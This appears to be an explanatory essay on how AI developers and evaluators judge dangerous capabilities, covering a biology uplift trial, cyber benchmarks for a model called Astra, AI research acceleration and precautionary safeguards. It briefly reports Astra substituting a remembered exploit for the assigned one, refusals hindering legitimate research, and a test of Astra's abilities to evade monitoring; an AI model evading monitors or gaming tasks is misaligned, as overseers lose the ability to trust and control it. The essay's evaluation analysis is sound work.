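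Those failures make it possible again to claim that a model lacks the abilities the new tasks cover. They also cost more to establish. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and METR would have to find a programmer who was free for a month. When METR's staff decide whether an evaluation is useful, the score also depends on their judgement.

### A trial with too few successes

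Testing people instead of models avoids some of these problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet (76 people) or the internet plus leading AI models without their safety classifiers (77 people). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

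Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval excludes a tripling of the success rate with AI, but a doubling and a halving are both well inside it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a success rate of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of 2.15. The final interval for the ratio doesn't exclude that value. The absolute difference between the two rates is more informative. A standard interval for it runs from about −10 to +7 points, which easily excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. The two results are compatible because the success rate without AI was only 6.6%, so doubling it would add just 6.6 points.

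The trial was underpowered because so few people succeeded. Given the actual success rate without AI, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If AI had no effect, an equivalence test would need roughly 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubled success rate.

The researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five laboratory tasks. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. A bell curve on the logarithmic scale closely matches these figures and implies about a 13% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 times (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis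 after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the p-value was 0.025. That would not be significant after Holm's correction for the four tasks examined separately, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but the same people had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so the 22 results are far from independent.

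Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures. The trial supports this if a substantial increase means a tripling, but not if it means a doubling. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because newer biology models make fewer errors, novices will probably get better at using AI, and developers can add tools that automate laboratory work. The trial also supplied the equipment and materials, so it can't show whether novices could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project on their own.

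A trial of computer-based tasks found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The contrast supports Hong and colleagues' view that performance on biology questions is a poor guide to performance in practical work. It doesn't establish how much AI helps with practical work, because Hong and colleagues' interval is so wide.

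### What developers use when scores run out

Developers first try to replace saturated tests with harder ones. OpenAI retired both tests it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity, but Astra already scores at or near the maximum on some of their replacements. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models attack 41 known flaws in a browser component. With four attempts per problem, it solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test added in this system card.

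OpenAI suspects that memory inflated Astra's ExploitBench result. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw in the task, then recalled a different one from a later year and used that instead. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a version built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

Expert-led tests of real software are harder to saturate. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. By the launch in September, the company had concluded that Astra met that level. The definition of Critical covers attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the experts had shown success against one browser and one operating system. These successes prove the ability on those two targets, but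 extending the conclusion to many systems takes judgement.

Outside tests show that the ability has limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, in a set built from real software and hardware. The higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that the grades are only a rough measure of difficulty. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges, but with so few, its success rate on problems like these could still be up to 35%.

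OpenAI still relies on scores to judge AI self-improvement. One test contains 41 real bugs from its own research that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 88%, so if the threshold is within that range, Astra's true rate could be above it.

Anthropic relies more on the judgement of its staff. For Opus 5, it concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier argument of this kind from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its original review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticised the staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness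 and framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

A larger survey would fix only the first of these faults. If 20 employees all said that a model couldn't replace a junior researcher, the rule for tests without failures would put the share of similar employees who disagree below 14%. This wouldn't limit the chance that they are all wrong, because they work at the same company and have seen the same model do the same things.

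Randomised trials of working programmers would be more objective, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls its own trial method unreliable for recent models. Some developers declined to take part or withheld some tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger than measured.

METR staff also spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was accelerating its research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

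The interval excludes zero acceleration, but if the danger threshold were a doubling, the result could not show whether it had been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

### Precaution, and who can check it

When the evidence is unclear, a developer can treat a model as dangerous without claiming to have proved it. OpenAI does this for Astra in biology. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds for High, but OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated. It therefore treats the model as High "precautionarily" and says laboratory studies may eventually change this conclusion. A trial like Hong and colleagues' would be a weak reason to change it, because it doesn't rule out a doubling of novices' success.

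The case for precaution is that leaving out safeguards a model needs can do more harm than adding safeguards it doesn't need. Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold, L the harm from leaving out needed safeguards, and C the cost of unneeded ones. Safeguards are worthwhile if p × L is greater than C. If L is 100 times C, any chance above 1% justifies them, and a result from a saturated test is rarely enough to put the chance below that.

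Precaution has drawbacks, including refusals that hinder legitimate research. It also can't settle every decision, because there is always some ability that nobody has strictly ruled out. OpenAI applies the precautionary label only at High, and rules out Critical in biology because Astra scored below the thresholds on four tests of biological prediction. It consulted 14 outside experts on where to set the thresholds for the three of these tests that are new, and it expects to revise both thresholds and methods. If those tests turn out to be poor substitutes for the real danger, the precautionary High label doesn't correct the mistake of ruling out Critical.

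The main objection to replacing scores with judgement is that outsiders can't check a judgement. Another laboratory can rerun a public benchmark to see whether it gets the same score, but it has no comparable way to test an employee's impression of a model. Companies also have a commercial interest in how their models are judged. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with Anthropic's safety classification of that model but thinks the process behind it is breaking down and may misclassify later ones.

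Independent reviewers help only partly. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of METR's account of its Anthropic study, says that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

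Scores involve judgement too, as OpenAI's thresholds and refusal adjustments show, so publishing a score doesn't make a decision objective. Recording choices before the results come in, such as the margin of an equivalence test or the score that would trigger stronger safeguards, makes the decision easier to check. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before participants began work, so readers can separate the planned comparison from the later modelling.

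Stating clearly what the evidence can't support also helps. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, and reported that Astra does. The institute also said that it had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitors, that limited time had restricted the analysis, and that one striking result might partly reflect contamination. It therefore made no claim about how well monitoring of Astra works overall.
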